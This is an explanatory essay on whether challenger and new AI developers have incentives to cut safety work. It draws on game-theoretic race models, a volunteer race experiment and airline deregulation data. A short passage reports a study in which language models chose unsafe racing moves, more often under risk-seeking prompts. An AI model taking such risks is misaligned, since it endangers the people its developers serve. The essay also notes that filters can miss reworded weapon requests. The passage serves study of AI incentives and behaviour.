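# Do Challengers and New Entrants in AI Have Reason to Break Safety Norms?

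## What is the race-to-the-top claim, and which developers does it have to reach?

In an AI "race to the top", competition pushes developers to match or exceed one another's safety standards. In a "race to the bottom", it pushes them to cut safety work to keep up. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has long justified its existence partly by the idea of a race to the top, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the idea's best-known advocate.

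Much of what AI companies do to limit severe risks began as voluntary practice. If competition spreads good practice, a careful leading company can improve how other companies behave without waiting for legislation. But companies that are behind need to catch up, and safety work takes time and money, so it is far from obvious that a richer rival's example will persuade them to follow.

### Leaders and challengers at the end of 2026

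The frontier means the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that builds them, and a leader is a frontier developer with an established safety programme. At the end of 2026, the leaders are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, published a new version of its capability index in late October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. The same three companies received the highest grades in July, when seven outside experts assessed safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

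A challenger is a developer trying to catch up with the leaders. The July index covered six: Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. xAI, also called SpaceXAI in 2026, is Elon Musk's company and the maker of Grok. The index did not cover Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis's table, at 46 points, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify.

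How far the challengers appear to trail the leader depends a good deal on the test. On the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind. The firm then moved 60% of the index onto private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train on, and the gap became 12 points. In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026) writes that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 32 each, below Anthropic's lightweight Claude Haiku 5.5.

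Blind votes by users give a much narrower spread. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena ranking for the third week of November with 1527 points, while the highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point gap means users would pick the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons. These votes measure what users like rather than what models can do. Still, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh, so Meta, at least, is hard to classify as either a leader or a challenger.

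### The practices at stake

A safety norm is a practice that leading developers have said they follow to limit severe risks. The most basic one is testing a new model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. These tests do not always settle how large the risk is. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its safety policy, reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

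A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer says which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the original design had a series of capability levels, each with the safety and security measures needed to keep the risk acceptable, and a commitment to pause. If a model crossed a given level, stricter measures had to be in place.

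Those measures are mostly safeguards, which stop a model from helping with harm, and security, which protects the model weights from theft. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model and separate filters (classifiers) that scan the user's requests and the model's answers. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. The weights need protection because a thief who copies them has the model and can strip out its refusals. Even the leading developers protect their weights less well than they think is necessary. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping a top-priority operation by the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

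The remaining norms let outsiders check on developers. Developers publish model reports, which describe what a model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards it has. Anthropic now also publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months that assesses the overall level of risk. Developers also let outside testers examine their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed taking this further with embedded evaluators, a team from an independent organisation with ongoing access much like an employee's. The proposal is modelled on the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this before any rival did, and the White House accord of September 2026 advocated similar steps for the industry.

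Following a safety norm has a compliance cost, meaning the money, compute, delay and lost usefulness that the norm imposes on the developer. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's estimate that this delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. A company without a lead would have to make up the lost time in some other way.

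### The claim in its holders' words

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off a race in which corporations or nations deploy systems they cannot trust. It still argued that a safety-minded company has to build the largest models, because useful safety research needs them. It also promised to make commitments that outsiders could read and check, and to have an independent organisation evaluate its models.

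Amodei has explained the reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Perrigo recounts in *Inside Anthropic* that Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei concluded that restraint alone does little when the market rewards those who take risks. He wanted to change the payoffs so that the responsible choice would also be the profitable one. His co-founder Jack Clark described this as a bet that Anthropic would "show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

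Amodei (2026) gives the fullest statement of the claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practice is possible and then letting market-like forces spread it to the rest of the industry, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He thinks people underestimate these market-like forces because they are decentralised, somewhat like Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and presents the race to the top as a counterweight to it.

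Four channels should do the carrying, and they are different enough to keep apart.

Imitation is the simplest way for safety practices to spread. A company that publishes a safety method or policy spares others the work of inventing one and makes it harder for them to say that it can't be done. Anthropic openly shares research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and on constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles (Fortune, 2025). As an example of policies spreading, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

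Amodei's most vivid account is of recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it. This is his testimony about his own hiring, but the mechanism is plausible because few people can do frontier research.

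Clark's wager depends on customers. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a statement of company values, Anthropic asserts that the market agrees with it about the importance of reliable and secure systems. Amodei is more guarded in his latest essay, saying only that a similar dynamic sometimes occurs with customers or the media. He has also acknowledged a pull in the other direction, since rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point for their own products.

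The last channel is government. Anthropic hoped that frameworks like its own would become voluntary industry standards and then inform law, and it can point to some success. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that government action had been slow and that there had been little progress on safety at the US federal level. Unlike the other channels, law can bind a company that doesn't want to follow anyone's example. To the extent that the claim rests on law, competition among developers only has to produce a practice worth making into law.

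Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. The leading company has more influence over other developers' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. He made the point about influence in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces in full. Calvin had listed things Anthropic had done that didn't fit its image, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei called such items ordinary business. They are ordinary for a company that intends to stay at the frontier, which is what worries the critics.

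Some critics reject the race-to-the-top claim entirely. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026) that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that they might have avoided the race had they pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) argues that the strategy is deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If even a strong critic accepts that Anthropic has some influence, the more useful question is how far that influence extends among developers behind the leaders.

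### Who has to follow

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy "the other companies all followed suit". Anthropic's written assessment from 2026 is narrower, naming only the other two leaders, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as followers. Whether "all" is fair depends on which companies are counted. As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had still found no published framework at three of the nine developers it graded.

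These channels are probably weaker for challengers and new entrants than for leading developers. Amodei's account of recruitment applies to companies that made an offer to the same candidate. A customer's preference for safety affects a developer only if that customer might otherwise have bought from it, and a California statute has limited force over a laboratory in Beijing. Challengers also differ in what they stand to lose.

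A fast follower, such as Z.ai, reproduces a leader's results soon after the leader achieves them. In October 2026, Anthropic said that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos at exploiting software flaws. No Anthropic model is publicly known to have shown that skill before February. The capability lag, the time a challenger needs to match a leader, was about eight months for that skill. Anthropic kept its model from general release for the first four of those months.

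A late entrant has to build models, a customer base and a safety team all at once, when the leaders are already established. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, is an example. An open-weight developer, such as DeepSeek, releases its model weights for others to run. It cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and filters on its own servers don't affect copies running elsewhere. Some companies fit more than one description. Z.ai also publishes weights, and DeepSeek is also a late entrant.

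Defection means failing to follow a safety norm while others do. A developer may never adopt the norm, for example by releasing powerful models without publishing a safety framework. It may adopt the norm only in writing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had a framework with risk thresholds, but no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. A developer may also apply the norm weakly, for example by installing a filter that catches blunt requests for help with a weapon but misses the same requests when they are slightly reworded. Or it may stop following the norm.

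Some of these forms of defection are easier to see than others. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a framework, but finding a weak filter takes skilled testing, and learning whether a framework governs real decisions may take access to the company's internal records. Job candidates and customers can reward only what they can observe, so competition could do more to increase the number of published policies than to make developers more cautious.

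Withdrawal also shows that challengers are not the only developers who defect. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models come close to a danger threshold, and some cite what competitors do. A competitor clause lets a developer relax its own safety requirements if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

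The first question about challengers is whether the pressure to improve safety that Amodei describes reaches them through any of the four channels. The second is whether they weaken the leaders' safety standards by giving the leaders a reason, or an excuse, to relax. The answer to one may not settle the other. A challenger that ignores every norm may be too far behind for any leader to care. A challenger may also adopt all the norms and still frighten a leader into hurrying by closing the gap.

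## Why would a developer that is behind gain more by cutting safety?

A developer that skips a safety norm releases its model sooner and avoids the cost of complying, but it runs a greater risk of a scandal, a lawsuit or something worse. Being behind affects both the benefits and the potential losses, but it probably affects the losses more, because a challenger usually has less to lose.

That conclusion rests on economic reasoning rather than measurement. Most of the formal models describe a race for one enormous prize, and several are about states rather than companies. They indicate the direction of an incentive more reliably than its strength.

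### What speed is worth

An earlier release brings in revenue sooner and improves a developer's chance of ending up ahead of its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these benefits in a model of three identical labs. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three, and faster research makes a catastrophe more likely. Gan calculates that a lab will accept an extra month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Of those points, 0.25 make up for receiving income later, 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and 7.5 come from the contest with the other labs.

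Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so the contest's dominance is partly an assumption. The model still helps show that a head start matters only relative to rivals. If every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, the four months for which Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release would change the odds by a factor of about 1.35.

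### What a challenger has to lose

A scandal hurts a company by driving away customers, staff and investors, and a start-up has far fewer of these to lose than the leaders do. A scandal can also quickly destroy a company's reputation for caution, but this is no threat to a company that never claimed to be cautious.

How much a developer could lose from a scandal depends on how much business it has at risk, which can be quite different from its position in AI. Meta and Alibaba Cloud are challengers, but Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Alibaba has a huge online shopping business. If a reckless AI release turned people or governments against the whole company, either could lose far more than a start-up funded by investors.

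Legal liability also deters a small company less. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and its shareholders can normally lose only what they put in. If a model caused $5 billion of harm, a company with $50 billion in assets could pay for all of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to be careful. A company with $500 million would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damages, and the victims would bear the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Company size matters less when the harm is very small or very large, because almost any developer can pay for a minor harm and none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

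Compliance is often harder on small firms because much of the cost is fixed. A developer has to write a safety framework, hire biologists to test its model and secure its weights whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If all this cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Some costs grow with use. A classifier that screens every request uses more computing power as requests increase, so a small developer pays less for it in total. But a small developer may also have to take its few good researchers off the next model to do the testing, delaying that model.

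Finally, a small developer can free-ride on the industry's reputation. If an accident led governments to restrict AI generally, a company with 40% of the market would bear roughly 40% of the industry's losses, while a company with 2% would bear roughly 2% and still keep everything it had saved by skipping safety tests. The small company also benefits from trust in its larger competitors, since a customer who has had good experiences with a leader's chatbot may assume that a cheaper one is just as safe.

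### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine. Three firms are each in a separate race for a prize worth 100. Cutting safety multiplies a firm's odds of winning by 1.5, the same increase it would get from a head start of between five and six months in Gan's calibration. Cutting safety also brings a 10% chance of a scandal that destroys the firm's existing business.

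Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A leader with an 80% chance of winning has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting safety raises them to 6 to 1, or a chance of 85.7%. With a prize of 100, the extra 5.7 percentage points are worth 5.7, but the leader risks a tenth of a business worth 80, or 8.

| Illustrative firm | Chance of winning with full safety | Chance after cutting safety | Expected gain | Existing business | Expected loss | Net result of cutting |
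|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 | 80 | 8.0 | −2.3 |
| Challenger | 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 | 15 | 1.5 | +5.8 |
| Distant firm | 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

The leader does better by complying and the challenger by cutting, mainly because they have different amounts to lose. Their expected gains from cutting are fairly close, but their expected losses differ more than fivefold. If the firms swapped the amounts they have to lose, their choices would swap too. A leader with only 15 to lose would expect to gain 5.7 and lose 1.5 by cutting, so it would cut. A challenger with 80 to lose would expect to gain 7.3 and lose 8, so it would comply.

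Position in the race mostly affects the size of the gain. With these odds, the gain peaks at about 10 for a firm with a 45% chance of winning, and it shrinks towards nothing for firms that are nearly certain to win or lose. The example also assumes that a firm keeps the prize after a scandal. If a scandal meant losing the prize as well, the leader's prospects of the prize would fall by 2.9, because it has a likely victory to lose, while the challenger's would still rise by 4.5.

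Gan's formula supports the same conclusion. Each lab in the model has a business that it keeps no matter who wins, unless there is a catastrophe. Tripling the value of that business relative to the prize would cut the contest's contribution from 7.5 points to 3.75. But the labs in the model are identical, so applying this result to a rich leader and a poor challenger is an extrapolation.

### When each team responds to the others

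The example assumes that rivals don't respond to each other. The best-known model in which they do is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, *n* teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

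A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity should be high if the winner takes the whole market and low if second place still pays well. A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking.

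The outcome depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. When every team knows every capability, the best team lowers its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. This happens at *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the capability gap between the two teams and *e* is the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.25, the winner's safety is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.5 or more lets the best team choose total safety without being undercut.

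When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its capability, *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the level of enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions. With two teams and full enmity (*e* = 1), the formula becomes *c*/2, so a team with half the capability of the other takes half as much care.

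When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same level of safety. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams rises.

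In this model, information can raise the risk of disaster. When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams that don't know even their own capabilities face a 50% chance of disaster. If each knows at least its own capability, the chance is 67%. For five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

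Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, a lab will accept a month of delay only if it removes at least 5.0 points of hazard. That threshold rises to 8.3 points with three labs and 10.6 with four. A new entrant could therefore increase the pressure on every lab even if it followed every norm. This result assumes that the industry's total hazard stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

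Armstrong and colleagues give some support to the idea that weaker teams take less care, but their reason differs from the one in the worked example. In their model, a weak team cuts safety because it can't win on skill. The teams own nothing before the race, and a disaster is equally bad for all of them. The model also leaves out customers, courts and fixed costs. Adding these would probably strengthen a poor challenger's incentive to cut safety, but could weaken the incentive for a challenger with a large business elsewhere.

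### When developers copy what works

Amodei hopes good practice will spread partly through imitation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) is directly relevant to that hope because it models a population of developers who tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

Developers race in pairs over a number of rounds. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s* (which here no longer means a level of safety). They divide the round's sales according to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a large final prize. A developer who is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that takes away everything it has earned. In each round, others may also discover its unsafe conduct, in which case it earns nothing from that round.

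In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the sales along the way. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it and finish *s* times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would do better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one finishes first and takes the whole prize. Safe practice therefore spreads only if *p* is above the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3*s*).

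If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of ruin are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these thresholds, the developers would all be better off if they were all safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Leading by example is therefore unlikely to work in a short race, because developers copy the safe strategy only when the unsafe one is very likely to ruin them. Discovering unsafe behaviour helps little, because a developer that is found out loses one round's sales but keeps its chance at the prize. Adding developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move doesn't help either. Below 33%, unsafe development is also better for the developers as a group, but the model includes only their payoffs and not harm to the public.

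In a long race, the final prize is remote, so each round's sales matter more, as in an ordinary market. Unsafe developers become rare in such a race once setbacks or being caught are likely enough. A challenger that expects one developer to win everything within two years therefore has much less reason to protect its reputation than a challenger that plans to sell AI for decades.

The developers in this model all start from the same position, so it can't show what happens to one that is already behind. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) introduced one kind of inequality by letting some developers compete with many rivals and others with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and the results suggest that influencing a few well-connected developers could shift the rest. That is encouraging for the race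 to the top if the leaders are the well-connected ones. But these developers differ only in their connections, while a real challenger also differs in capability and assets.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival or help a safe one. They might refuse to work with the unsafe rival, for example, or share knowledge and staff with the safe one. If a punishment is severe enough to halt both developers, safe practice wins throughout the range in which imitation would otherwise spread unsafe practice. But punishment, unlike rewards, can also hold back innovation that would have been worth the risk.

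### When the competitors are unequal

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and "decisiveness" is how reliably the better performer wins. Cutting safety gains little when decisiveness is low, because a weak state can still get lucky. Both states have a strong reason to cut safety in a highly decisive race, where a tiny advantage settles the result.

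In a modelled race where the better performer always wins and both sides know the gap between them, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, as in the earlier model. The laggard's safety is the leader's multiplied by one minus enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.25. If the gap grows to 0.5, the figures rise to 1 and 0.5. So the laggard takes less care than the leader, and both take less care as the gap narrows.

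A developer that doesn't know how far behind it is may behave differently. If each side knows only its own capability, weaker competitors are less careful, however far behind they really are. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, apparently hoping the United States would back down. The Americans believed they were far behind and built missiles rapidly. When they discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

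The model also includes a form of free-riding. In its basic version, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, safety can fall by half if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. AI resembles this second version in at least one respect, since a developer can have an accident with a powerful model even if it doesn't win.

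Other models also find that a laggard's behaviour depends on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, while a capable and very hostile one is willing to take the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study whether states would pause work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance). In one situation they describe, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

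These results fit a fast follower such as Z.ai better than a developer several years behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that lagging players chose the unsafe option more often, which gives the results some behavioural support. But "enmity" between states includes the fear of military defeat. A company that loses the AI race can still sell a cheaper product, lease out its computers or find a buyer, so companies should usually have less incentive to gamble than states.

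### Why a challenger might comply anyway

A firm that has no hope of winning may stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that economists, including Christopher Harris and John Vickers in the 1980s, have studied this discouragement in models where firms watch each other's progress. In the worked example, the distant firm's chance at the prize is worth 2 if it complies and about 3 if it cuts safety, so it should drop out if staying in the race costs more than that.

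Whether a developer that is behind gives up depends on how much racing costs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost, and only the most advanced firm's capability creates danger. In the equilibrium where firms restrain themselves, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up. Frontier AI is extremely expensive to develop, which makes followers more likely to give up, but they can also earn money from models that are never the best. A company that leaves the race to sell cheap, older technology no longer needs to hurry, but it still saves money by skipping safety tests.

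Safety may also slow followers less than it slowed the leaders. The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that precautions slow every team equally, but a real challenger can read a leader's published framework and reuse its training methods. Suppose that, because of this copying, cutting safety multiplies the challenger's odds by only 1.1 instead of 1.5. The expected gain in the example then falls from 7.3 to 1.6, barely more than the expected loss of 1.5. This seems to me a stronger objection than discouragement, because it applies to the close followers who otherwise have the most reason to cut safety.

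But a published method doesn't come with the experts to apply it, and a developer that copies a testing procedure still has to wait for the results before it releases the model.

A newcomer may also need a reputation for safety more than an established company does. A bank or hospital choosing a supplier may trust a familiar name but ask an unknown one for proof. If so, the challenger has more to lose than its existing business, because a scandal would also drive away the customers it hopes to win. The challenger in the example would comply if it had about 73 at stake instead of 15, so its future sales to cautious buyers would have to be worth at least 58. That is a lot for a firm of its size, but plausible if its whole plan is to sell to banks and hospitals. It is much less plausible for a company that gives its models away or sells mainly on price. Even a company that wants cautious buyers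 gains from real precautions only if those buyers can tell them apart from a well-written policy.

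## What do experiments and older industries show about competitors who are behind?

Formal models predict that a competitor who trails will often take more risks, but this prediction depends on their assumptions about what competitors want. Too few companies build advanced AI to test it statistically, but laboratory races can involve hundreds of people, and older industries have left accident and pollution records for hundreds of firms. This evidence gives the prediction less support than one might expect. People in the laboratory react more clearly to what a rival does than to being behind, and the airline and chemical industries don't divide neatly into careful leaders and reckless newcomers.

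### A race between paired volunteers

The most direct test is an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move, which advanced them one step, and an Unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

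Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one if they differed. At the end, only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

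In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Unsafe was still tempting, because a single Unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe, and in a nine-round race it brought at most a 10% risk of a setback.

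Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The results did not support either of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting data, which were that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their attitude to risky gambles would affect how often they played Unsafe.

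Play was significantly less safe in the 10% race, but that race was added months later with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% race and 23% in the 60% race, so the level of risk was not the only thing that changed.

The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not specify in advance, so it is more likely to be a fluke. The strongest such pattern is that players are more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent has just done so. For a player who has just played Safe, is about level in the race and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, the chance rises to about 65%. In the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, it rises only to 57%, and the result narrowly misses statistical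 significance.

The evidence on race position is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a lead of one full step lowers a 50% chance of an Unsafe move to about 43%. This estimate accounts for each player's first move and has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect.) Without accounting for the first move, the p-value is 0.113. The direction of the effect also depends on the player's last move, because players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again after choosing it themselves. Players who are ahead are also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe in a simpler analysis that does not separate these situations.

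"Drives" is therefore too strong a word for the title, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as causes. The rules should also have made any effect of falling behind easy to detect. Only winners risked a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could earn more points in each round by playing Unsafe, without that risk.

The design could also hide a real effect of position. Both players started level, so a player could only fall behind by choosing Safe more often than the opponent. Cautious people therefore end up behind, which makes trailing players look safer than they would if position were a matter of luck. The estimated effect of position does get stronger once the analysis includes the first move, a rough guide to a player's caution. An experiment that gave one player in each pair a random head start could separate the effect of position from that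 of caution. Until someone runs one, this experiment is only weak evidence for the models' prediction about laggards. It is better evidence that people answer one reckless move with another, which could affect leaders as much as challengers.

Older contest experiments give the prediction more support. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything. The effect varies with the contest's rules and with whether the person won or lost earlier rounds. Few of those contests had a move that speeds up progress while building up danger, which is the choice an AI developer faces when it considers skipping a test.

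### The same race with language models

Both researchers also contributed to a companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven AI models with the human players over the first five rounds of the race. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

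The models responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as the theory would predict. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who often choose Unsafe get ahead, a selection problem that also affects the human data. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

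The wording of the prompt mattered far more. Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. These results are better evidence of how prompts affect models than of how companies behave.

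The study's reanalysis of the human players is more useful here. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict people's next move. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight, and the gap between the players carried 14%. Even with all its inputs, the model did only slightly better than chance.

### New airlines after deregulation

The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and new companies soon began competing with the established ones on price. If being new and short of money makes a firm cut safety, these new airlines should have done so. The most alarming comparison comes from *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), as reported in the research review *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991). Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 870,000 per flight on 19 new jet airlines, and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones.

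That large difference rests on three crashes. Sixteen of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths, and the other three had one fatal accident each. The new airlines flew so few people that one crash could greatly change their average. There was also some doubt about which airlines were new. Studies of this kind counted World Airlines as an entrant, although it had flown charters before deregulation. It had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, a rate of more than 51 accidents per million departures, compared with 12.5 for the next-worst large airline.

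The new airlines were not significantly worse when measured by accidents of all kinds, which are more common than fatal ones and so give a steadier measure. One of the studies that Rose reviews covered 105 airlines from 1971 to 1987 and found that new ones had less than half the accident rate of established ones, other things being equal. Another study, by Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, found no significant difference. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, they added that new airlines seemed, "if anything", to spend more of their resources on maintenance.
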